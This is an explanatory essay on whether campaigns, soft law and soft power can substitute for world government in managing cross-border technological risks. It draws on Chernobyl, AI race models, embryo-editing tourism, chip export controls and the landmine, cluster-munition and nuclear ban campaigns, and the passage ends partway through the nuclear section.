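# Can civil society and soft power replace global government in managing technological risks that cross borders?

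## The question, the terms and the range of options

A transnational technological risk is a danger from a technology whose harm can fall largely outside the country that develops or uses it. Nuclear reactors and weapons, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence all carry such risks. National governments regulate dangerous technologies at home, but no government has authority over all the countries that a single accident or misuse may affect. People have argued since 1945 over what should fill that gap. Some want a world government, or at least international law with the force of a constitution. Others think that campaigns, professional standards, voluntary promises and regular contact between officials can manage the risks well enough without either.

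Sweden faced this gap in April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. On the morning of 28 April, two days after the explosion, staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station measured rising radioactivity on colleagues walking through a monitor, and the station evacuated part of its site. Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout* (1986), describe how Swedish agencies then worked out the cause themselves. The defence research institute's measurements pointed to a reactor accident and ruled out a bomb. Calculations traced the air back towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, and suspicion first fell on the wrong plant, Ignalina in Lithuania. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only on the evening of 28 April, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, an account from Sweden's geological survey (SGU). Cows could not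 graze freely all over Sweden again until 25 June.

A Swedish factory that hid a leak would have had to answer to Swedish inspectors, courts and police, but no one had that kind of authority over the Soviet Union. Benedict (2015), in *Global Governance*, traces a state's power to enforce its rules to a social contract, in which citizens give up some of their rights to a government in return for protection and order. The world as a whole has no such contract, and no world body has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

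The same dependence on other people's candour recurred in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and kept their methods unpublished. But people everywhere use the internet for banking and messages. According to Arab News' *Germany's cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades*, the German agency based its assessment on "available information" and could not rule out that existing encryption methods would fail in the foreseeable future. Even the US government seems to have relied on asking the companies to cooperate. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find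 cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency requested a halt to the research, which the companies appear to be continuing.

### The terms

The American political scientist Joseph Nye began writing about soft power in 1990. In *The Future of American Soft Power* (Social Europe, 2025), he defines power as the ability to get others to do what you want, through coercion, payment or attraction. He calls the first two hard power and attraction soft power. A country's soft power comes from its culture, political values and foreign policies. In *Whatever Happened to Soft Power* (2022), Nye adds that small countries and organisations can have it too. One of his examples is the papacy, which Stalin mocked for having no divisions and which has outlived the Soviet Union. Nye's general rule is that hard power usually wins in the short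 term and soft power often prevails in the long term. But outlasting a rival is not the same as changing what it does, and soft power may act too slowly to protect against a technology that changes within months.

Global civil society consists of the non-governmental organisations, movements, professional bodies and campaigns that act across borders, such as Amnesty International. Definitions differ on whether it includes businesses. Keane's *Global Civil Society?* (2001) includes them, listing Sony and News Corporation beside Amnesty and the Red Cross. Helmut Anheier, Marlies Glasius and Mary Kaldor, who edited the yearbook in which his chapter appeared, placed global civil society between the family, the state and the market, which leaves most firms out. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing dangerous technologies, since the firm that builds the technology is often the party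 that campaigners want to restrain. Keane counted some 40,000 not-for-profit organisations working internationally at the time, which together spent more than the United Nations did (leaving aside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund). He also pointed to regions where civil society could survive only underground, and a campaign has little influence over a laboratory in such a place.

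Soft law means written standards, principles or pledges that states or firms adopt without a legal duty to keep them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began as soft law in 1948, and judges now cite it. A government network is regular cooperation between officials of different countries with no treaty organisation above them. In the Basel Committee, for example, central bankers and bank supervisors agree on common rules, which each country then writes into its own law. Benedict notes that such networks can be quicker and more flexible than formal international institutions.

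A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that consent to it. The Chernobyl accident led governments to adopt one within five months, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, on 26 September 1986. It came into force a month later. Article 2 obliges a state to give notice of an accident "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties, a few of them international organisations (*Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). The convention does not bind states that never joined, and it gives nobody the power to punish a party that fails to give notice.

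A supranational institution's decisions bind its member states even when some disagree. The closest example is the European Union, where a government that loses a vote on product safety must still apply the law. But *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, points out that member states have kept security decisions for themselves, and that the Union could not stop Britain from taking part in the Iraq war.

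A global government would be a single authority with power to make, judge and enforce law over all states and people. None has ever existed, so the only examples are designs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) lists the minimum requirements that the legal scholar Richard Falk set in 1995: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. Falk himself thought that humane governance was possible without meeting all these requirements, and that it was more likely and more desirable that way.

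Constitutionalised international law, an idea that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas did much to develop, means international law with higher rules that bind all states, limit all public power and have courts to apply them. It could exist with or without a world state. Part of it already exists, since lawyers recognise a handful of peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty may set aside.

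### From persuasion to a world state

These means of governing form a rough ladder, according to how much room they leave a state that would rather not comply.

| Means | Whom it binds | Can a state stay out? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Nobody | Yes | Nobody, though refusal may cost reputation or sales |
| Voluntary pledge | Those who make it, morally but not legally | Yes, and it can drop the pledge later | Critics, customers and peers |
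| Government network | The officials taking part, through their own national rules | Yes | Each country's own regulators and courts |
| Treaty | The states that consent | Yes, by not joining | Mainly the parties themselves, sometimes with an international court or inspectorate |
| Constitutional law | All states | No | Courts rule, and national governments carry out the rulings |
| World state | All states and all people | No | Its own courts and police |

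The most important division is between treaties and constitutional law, because constitutional law can bind a state without its consent. The European Union has features of both, since states choose to join but can then be outvoted. Only a world state would take enforcement away from national governments. Under constitutional law without one, they would still control the police and armies, and a court that ruled against a powerful country would need other countries to act on the ruling.

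Giving an institution more authority does not guarantee better results. In 2015, Benedict contrasted four decades of failure at UN conferences that tried to commit states to cutting carbon emissions with the success of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only collects and reports what scientists have found. The comparison is a little unfair, since reporting evidence costs governments far less than closing power stations. But it does suggest looking at what a task involves before deciding how much authority it requires.

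Some international coordination needs almost no enforcement. Countries use Greenwich Mean Time to coordinate airline schedules and broadcasts without any police, because a country that ignored it would mostly inconvenience itself. Restraint with a dangerous technology is different. A country that holds back gives up profit or military advantage, while the safety it creates goes largely to others, so each country does best if the rest hold back and it carries on. Benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any is called free-riding. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the remedy has long been known to be an authoritative regime that organises a common solution and divides the burden fairly. People disagree about how much like a government that regime has to be.

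### What would count as a substitute

The American political scientist James Rosenau offered a way into that dispute. In *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics* (1992) he argued that every lasting human system has certain functions to perform, whether or not it has set up organisations to perform them. It must cope with outside threats, keep its internal conflicts from tearing it apart, find resources and frame goals. On this view one can ask which jobs get done and leave aside who holds the title of government. For a dangerous technology, six jobs cover most of what a national government does:

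- agenda-setting, or getting a danger onto the list of things that somebody must deal with;
- rule-making, which settles what developers and users may do;
- verification, the checking, by inspection or technical means, of whether the parties keep their commitments;
- enforcement, which makes a breach costly or stops it;
- adjudication of disputes over what the rules mean and who has broken them;
- accountability to the people who live with the rules and the risks.

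The Chernobyl accident set the agenda, and the convention established a rule, but nobody became responsible for enforcing it. Sweden could already do some verification with about 25 radiation stations it had set up at the end of the 1950s to track fallout from weapons tests.

A campaign or a network replaces government in one of these jobs only if it gets the job done without government backing. Some cases come close. Benedict observes that companies such as Nike and Apple will raise labour standards if they believe that news of bad conditions will hurt their sales. More often, informal arrangements supplement government. Private bodies issue directives that states ultimately enforce, and people comply voluntarily while knowing that civil or criminal sanctions are possible.

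Persuasion can also prepare the way for binding law. The Red Cross convinced military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims, and the Geneva Convention followed. This was a success for soft power, but it produced a treaty, so it is not evidence that persuasion can do without binding law.

Accountability is a weak point even where the other jobs get done. A campaign group, for example, may speak for millions of people who never chose it. Professional bodies set many of the standards, government agencies implement them and voluntary organisations monitor compliance, but Benedict points out that none of these rests on democratic representation or equal participation.

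### How the argument began

The modern debate started with the atomic bomb. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, atomic scientists lobbied for international control of atomic energy, and Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. World government was a politically respectable idea in the United States for a few years. Twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions endorsing it by mid-1949, according to the commentary service PeaceVoice. That year, 91 members of the House of Representatives, 64 Democrats and 27 Republicans, proposed making world federation a "fundamental objective" of foreign policy. The Federation of American Scientists lists John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford among the House sponsors and counts another 21 sponsors in the Senate.

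Serious talk of world government had largely stopped by the 1950s. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic weapons, had already failed in 1946, and the Cold War made agreement between Washington and Moscow on a common government unthinkable. Soviet leaders treated Western schemes as attempts to impose "American monopolistic capitalism" on the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the United States, the House Un-American Activities Committee investigated the United World Federalists, the movement's main organisation.

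When the Cold War ended, scholars returned to the problem using the term "governance". Rosenau's chapter opened *Governance without Government*, a volume he edited with Ernst-Otto Czempiel. He uses "government" to mean activities backed by formal authority and police powers. "Governance" is broader and includes any activities backed by shared goals, whether or not law prescribes them or police enforce them. A field of activity can therefore be regulated effectively without any formal authority over it.

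Rosenau held that governance works only if the majority accepts it, or at least the most powerful of those it affects, whereas a government can function despite widespread opposition. With a dangerous technology, the most powerful parties are often the ones developing it, so this acceptance may be missing where the danger is greatest. He also treated governance as effective by definition, and described cases where the necessary functions are not performed as anarchy or chaos. Finding governance without government in one field therefore does not show that it is available in another.

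The term spread quickly after 1995, when an international Commission on Global Governance published its report and the journal *Global Governance* began to appear. It was applied so widely that Dingwerth and Pattberg (2006), in *Global Governance as a Perspective on World Politics*, could quote the complaint that it "appears to be virtually anything". Rosenau (2003), in *Globalization and Governance*, used it for the sum of the world's formal and informal rule systems, which he admitted were highly fragmented and barely coordinated.

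The American legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued in 2004 that networks of regulators, judges and legislators could be more effective, and perhaps more just, than global institutions set above nation-states. The political scientist Thomas Weiss regretted the turn away from world government and called the existing voluntary bodies and networks "so obviously inadequate" to the problems they faced. In *Is 'Good-Enough' Global Governance Good Enough?* (2014), he conceded that informal approaches had helped with global problems in general but denied that they could manage the spread of advanced weapons, for which he wanted international institutions "with teeth". Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations who expects a world state to emerge eventually, saw "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers" as the key problem for any arrangement short of one.

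## Why national governments acting alone fall short

A national government's regulators, courts and police have no power beyond its borders. This leaves three problems: the harm may fall on foreigners, developers can move to a country with looser rules, and a careful country may lose out to a less careful one.

### Harm to people without a vote

In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) judges that the Chernobyl reactor's Soviet design, the RBMK, put efficiency ahead of safety. Swedish farmers suffered some of the consequences but had no say in the choice of design.

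Suppose a safety system costs $10 million and would prevent $4 million of expected harm at home and $20 million abroad. Installing it would leave the world $14 million better off. But a government that answers only to its own voters would be spending $10 million to save them $4 million, and it would probably refuse even if it were careful and well informed. The other countries at risk could offer to pay for the system, but they would first have to know about the danger, and each would prefer the others to pay.

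### Work that moves to the laxest country

The Economist's *Recent events highlight an unpleasant scientific practice* (2019) describes ethics dumping. Researchers from one country, usually a rich one with strict rules, go to a poorer country with laxer laws to run an experiment that their own country would forbid or frown on.

Embryo editing is a useful test of national regulation because so many countries restrict it. According to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), 70 countries have laws against changing the DNA that a child will pass on. For about a decade, the US Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills. The rider stops the Food and Drug Administration from even considering a trial with edited embryos, according to the science magazine Undark (2026).

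Some companies have responded by looking abroad. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive, a San Francisco startup, had been searching for places that allow embryo editing. The United Arab Emirates was one candidate, according to Business Standard (2025), although Preventive says it will not begin human trials until it has established safety. The co-founder of another startup, Bootstrap Bio, suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group.

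These companies were exploring a move, but the reports do not show that any of them made one. Patients, however, have travelled abroad for three-person IVF, a fertility technique that adds a small amount of DNA from a third person to an embryo. It is illegal in the United States, and Britain allows it only at one academic centre and only to reduce the risk of passing on mitochondrial disease. UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT* summarises an investigation by the medical news site STAT, which found intermediaries offering the technique to older women as a treatment for infertility. Patients travelled to a clinic in Albania. One British couple paid an American company tens of thousands of dollars for access to the procedure abroad. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the bioethicist R. Alta Charo says she fears that "genome-editing tourism"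 will come next.

In an essay in *Science*, the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues argue that a country may be lax without having chosen to be, because it has no law on the subject and little capacity to govern it. The reason affects the remedy, since a government that has never considered the question may welcome a model law, while one that wants the business that lax rules attract will not. International texts do little to fill the gap. Many countries have written the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code on human experiments, into their own law, but The Hastings Center's *Transcending Borders in the Ethical Oversight of Human Genome Editing* points out that the declaration does not mention genetic experiments.

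National bans still achieve something. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American rider had "held a line" and bought time for debate. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, says it will work only in the United States, and it hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. But a ban may not buy much time. At a 2025 meeting in California, the biologist Max Berry estimated that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. About a month earlier, three professional societies had estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

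### A race between two states

A country can also make its neighbours less cautious without anyone crossing a border. Trager warns, for example, that states trying to keep up with their adversaries may deploy autonomous weapons without adequate safety testing.

A small example shows when this happens. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a dangerous technology or race to develop it. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because both have spent heavily and neither has gained a lead. Racing also risks a disaster that crosses the border, so each state that races reduces *both* states' expected payoffs by x. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

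| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 − x, 5 − x |
| **A races** | 5 − x, 1 − x | 2 − 2x, 2 − 2x |

If B holds back, A compares 5 − x with 3, so racing pays as long as x is below 2. If B races, A compares 2 − 2x with 1 − x, and racing pays only if x is below 1. B faces the same choice. The outcome therefore depends on x:

- With x below 1, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. At x = 0.5 both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
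- With x between 1 and 2, a state wants to race only if the other does not, so one races and one holds back. At x = 1.5 the racer gets 3.5 and the other state loses 0.5. Each would rather be the racer, and if both insist on it they lose 1 each.
- With x above 2, holding back is better whatever the other state does. At x = 2.5 a lone racer would get 2.5, less than the 3 it already had.

Nobody knows the true value of x for a new technology, so states act on their estimates of it. Persuasion works by changing those estimates. If scientists convinced both governments that x was 2.5 and not 0.5, the race would end without penalties. If they convinced only A, A would hold back, but B would keep racing because it would still expect a payoff of 4.5.

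Enforcement changes the payoff from racing without changing x. With a penalty p on any state that races, holding back becomes the better choice in every case once x + p is above 2. If both states believe x is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 1.5, but if a campaign has already convinced them that x is 1.5, the penalty only has to exceed 0.5. So persuasion can reduce the enforcement a problem needs even where it cannot replace enforcement entirely. But x includes only the damage to the two states, not to the rest of the world, so two well-informed governments could still race and harm everyone else.

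Much of the academic dispute over racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, is about which of these games states are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing. It argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

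*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, with players in its model racing however large the catastrophe would be. One change to the two-state example can produce a similar result. Suppose a disaster lowers each state's payoff by the same amount, x, whether one state races or both do. A state that expects its rival to race then gets 2 − x by racing and 1 − x by holding back. Racing is better by 1 however large x is, because holding back no longer prevents that loss. If x is above 2, it is also stable for both to hold back, but only as long as each state trusts the other to do so. In that case, further warnings about the danger would not help much, but inspections that showed each state what the other was doing might.

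### When caution is a matter of degree

Real developers decide how many precautions to take, not just whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability *minus* safety wins, so taking fewer precautions improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

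Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. On the other side, it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and it has now made that victory riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

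s = μ / (en),

or at total safety if that figure comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because cutting corners matters less when skill decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
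|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about how the teams compare makes a race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Inspections meant to calm a race could therefore make it worse, since an inspector who checks safety may also reveal who is ahead. The paper acknowledges that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

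Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

In the model, unlike in the two-state example, persuasion can also reduce the risk by making governments fear each other's success less. They would then take more care even if their view of the danger stayed the same, and with no such fear (e = 0), every team chooses total safety. The paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The percentages deserve little weight, though, because teams in the model choose once, cannot decline to compete and face no punishment afterwards. The model is better evidence of what raises or lowers the risk than of how large the risk is.

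### Which tasks need every country

Some global problems require far less cooperation than a race does. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), by the economist Scott Barrett, sorts global public goods by whose effort they depend on. A global public good is a benefit that no country can be excluded from and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. The examples below come mostly from a summary by the research group AI Impacts (2016) and a review of the book by the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009).

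| Kind | What supply depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one country or group that does most | Deflecting an asteroid, suppressing an outbreak at its source |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating polio, securing nuclear materials |
| Joint effort (Barrett's "aggregate effort") | The total of what all countries do | Slowing climate change, halting ozone loss |
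| Mutual restraint | Countries *not* doing something | Nuclear non-proliferation |

Barrett has a fifth kind, coordination, which covers common standards such as the shared clock time that airlines use.

National governments do best with "single best effort" goods, which one country can provide for everyone. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that if an asteroid were 25 years away, one country would find it worthwhile to deflect it alone. Anomaly expects countries to supply too little of such goods in general, since leaders would rather let someone else pay. Both can be right, because few dangers would motivate governments as strongly as an asteroid. Research on making a technology safer is largely a single best effort good, since one country can pay for it and everybody can copy the results.

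Weakest-link problems are much harder because every state must comply, and the chance of that falls as the number of states grows. If each state has a 95% chance of keeping dangerous material secure, and one state's lapse doesn't affect another's, the chance that all of them succeed is 86% for 3 states (0.95³) and 36% for 20 states (0.95²⁰). To raise the chance for 20 states to 90%, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Real states may be less independent than this. If the same pressures lead them all to comply, the joint chance will be higher, but a larger group will still have more places where something can go wrong.

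Anomaly concludes that weakest-link goods give every nation a reason to contribute to the development and stability of the others, since a failed state can undo everyone's work. Such help is more practical than lecturing, which will not make a country more reliable if it lacks guards and inspectors.

A ban on embryo editing looks like another weakest-link problem, since a single permissive country could defeat it. Barrett treats international bans on genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly objects that the concept of a public good suits outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial, such as clean air, and that nobody knows how many people hold an informed view on enhancement. The objection has force because a country that permits embryo editing may have considered the matter and disagreed. Outvoting that country would need a different justification from the one for securing plutonium.

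Governments attempting mutual restraint face the same incentives as those in the two-state race. AI Impacts notes that many countries have strong individual reasons to keep a nuclear deterrent, despite its cost.

### What a few capable states can do

By the same arithmetic, national governments acting alone are more likely to succeed when only a few of them matter. If three states control nearly all of a technology, the outcome depends on how reliable those three are, and the other 190 or so can do little to spoil it.

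AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries and companies. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

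Governments in such a position have at least three tools that need no world authority. Export controls keep essential equipment from countries that might misuse it. A government with many rich customers can also influence developers elsewhere by refusing market access to products that fail its safety tests, since most firms would rather pass the tests than lose the customers. Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause. If foreign victims can sue, the developer in the safety-system example has to bear some of the 20 of harm abroad.

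Export controls have had a measurable effect on AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. But Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power China has. Some of these chips seem to have passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

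The other two tools also have gaps. Market access gives a government no leverage over a military project that sells nothing. Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

Owners of key inventions can exert similar pressure. The Broad Institute, an American research centre, developed base and prime editing, two of the more precise ways to alter DNA, and its written licences forbid using them to make heritable changes in humans. But non-profit institutions and government agencies don't need a written licence for internal research.

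Trager thinks that concentrating autonomous weapons technology in a few states could support a workable bargain. Those states would have a reason to stop others from acquiring the technology, and they would offer security guarantees to countries that went without it. But he does not think the leading states can manage this individually. The Pentagon's promise to keep its own autonomous weapons under broad command and control, for instance, does nothing to stop such weapons from spreading elsewhere.

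This would leave the most capable states largely free to do as they liked. Trager accepts this, observing that states do not usually agree to arms control that would constrain the strongest among them. The United States can use export controls to slow a Chinese developer, but those controls do not limit an American one. People in other countries depend on American law and voters to do that, much as Swedish farmers depended on Soviet engineers.

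## How campaigns and public pressure change what states do

People outside a country cannot vote out a government that puts them at risk, but they can campaign against what it does. Political scientists have two main accounts of how a campaign can change a state's behavior without authority over it. One traces a single dispute from start to finish, and the other an idea as it spreads from country to country.

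### The boomerang

The American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out the first account in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the steps:

1. A local group asks for a change, and its own government blocks it.
2. The group takes its case to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) abroad.
3. Those organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions.
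4. The foreign governments or institutions press the government that blocked the change.

The complaint leaves the country and comes back with more force behind it, like a boomerang.

Argentina is one of Keck and Sikkink's main cases. After the military seized power in 1976, relatives of people it had abducted could get no answers from the police or the courts. They passed their evidence to groups abroad such as Amnesty International. The United States cut military aid, and in 1978 it withheld export finance until the junta agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which visited in 1979. Disappearances had fallen sharply by then, though the regime had also crushed most of its opponents. Washington's financial pressure was hard power in Nye's terms, but the campaigners supplied the evidence and gave Washington a reason to act.

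The first step is just as demanding, because it needs a local group that can survive. In a Carnegie Endowment study of six cross-border campaigns, Florini (2000) found that the movement against large dams had notable successes in countries with strong civil societies but failed in Lesotho and China. Governments have since learned to cut local groups off from their allies abroad. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 130 countries now restrict NGOs' access to foreign money.

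Dangerous technologies don't fit the pattern well. The people at risk may live in another country and know nothing about the danger, as Swedish farmers knew nothing about the reactor at Chernobyl. Those who do know are mostly engineers and officials, who may lose their jobs or go to prison for talking. So international NGOs often start these campaigns themselves. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes this variant, in which NGOs act after meeting an obstacle in international policy. Such a campaign doesn't have to wait for a local complaint, but its organisers have a weaker claim to speak for local people.

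### How a norm spreads

The second account, *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), divides the life of a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour, into three stages.

In the first stage, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman who helped found the Red Cross after seeing the battlefield of Solferino in 1859, is the classic example. If enough states agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and a second stage begins, a "cascade" in which other states join quickly, often without any pressure at home. They do so to look legitimate, to fit in with their peers and to think well of themselves. In the third stage the norm becomes a habit and people stop discussing it, as they have largely stopped debating whether armies may shoot medics.

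Women's suffrage, for example, spread much faster after the tipping point. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, or roughly one every four years. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, or more than two a year.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of the world's states have adopted them. They admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. A small model, adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows why prediction is hard. Imagine ten states. One will adopt a ban whatever the others do, the next will adopt it once one other state has, the next once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for the other nine. All ten adopt the ban. But if the second state waits for two others instead of one, the first state adopts the ban and no other state follows. The campaign looks like a complete failure, although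 nine of the ten states are just as willing as before.

In this theory, it matters which states adopt a norm as well as how many. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because both made them, whereas a country that had never made or laid them was not. Drawing on Keck and Sikkink's work, the paper also argues that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to effect is short, as it is when a child steps on a mine.

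### Four weapons campaigns

Since 1992 campaigners have tried to repeat much the same feat with four kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | Campaign began | Treaty | Parties | Major powers outside | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel landmines | 1992 | Signed 1997, in force 1999 | 162 (November 2026) | United States, Russia, China, India | Over 55 million stockpiled mines destroyed; 6,929 casualties in 2025 from mines and other explosive remnants |
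| Cluster munitions | 2003 | Signed 2008, in force 2010 | 112 (September 2026) | United States, Russia, China, India | 1.49 million stockpiled munitions destroyed; 1,063 casualties in 2025 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2007 | Adopted 2017, in force 2021 | 74 (late 2025) | All nine nuclear-armed states | No warheads dismantled under the treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | None | None | No treaty to join | No rule whose effect anyone could measure |

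**Landmines.** When NGOs launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, most governments called a ban utopian, according to *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999). Jody Williams coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. The existing forum for such weapons, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, works by consensus and produced only modest limits in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside that forum. *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford) explains that these negotiations had a short timetable and used majority voting. They went ahead without many of the major powers. The United States stayed out after failing to get an exception for Korea.

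By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban on landmines. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, and about 300 NGOs attended. But the international campaign may deserve less credit than it received. Florini found that governments, except Japan's, responded far more to campaigns by their own citizens than to the international coalition.

Destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty mattered, because destroyed mines can't be laid. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's own annual survey, counted 94 parties that had finished destroying their stockpiles, but Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by well over a decade.

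The casualty figures are much harder to interpret. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts the 2025 total at its highest since 2020. But Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These two countries, neither of which has joined the treaty, account for half the world total. Improvised mines, which are mostly the work of armed groups, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. The treaty has little direct effect on armed groups or on countries that haven't joined it.

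Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some don't explode until a civilian touches them. Norway led treaty negotiations modelled on those for landmines, with a similar result. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party to the treaty since 2008. But casualties more than tripled, from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, and Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026) places 927 of the 2025 casualties in Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the treaty, and both have used the weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Carey's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) attributes 946 of the 2025 casualties to new attacks and only 117 to remnants.

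The parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have not used these weapons, but this is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it looks. The states most likely to use cluster munitions never joined, and some members might not have used them even without the treaty.

**Nuclear weapons.** The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons borrowed the landmine campaign's strategy, including its emphasis on what the weapon does to human bodies. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons completely, but every nuclear-armed state boycotted the talks. None of those nine states has joined the treaty, and they are the critical ones for this norm. The norm has therefore not tipped, although the treaty's 74 parties are more than a third of the world's states, which should be enough by a simple head count. Supporters hope that stigma will slowly influence the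 nuclear-armed states and their allies.

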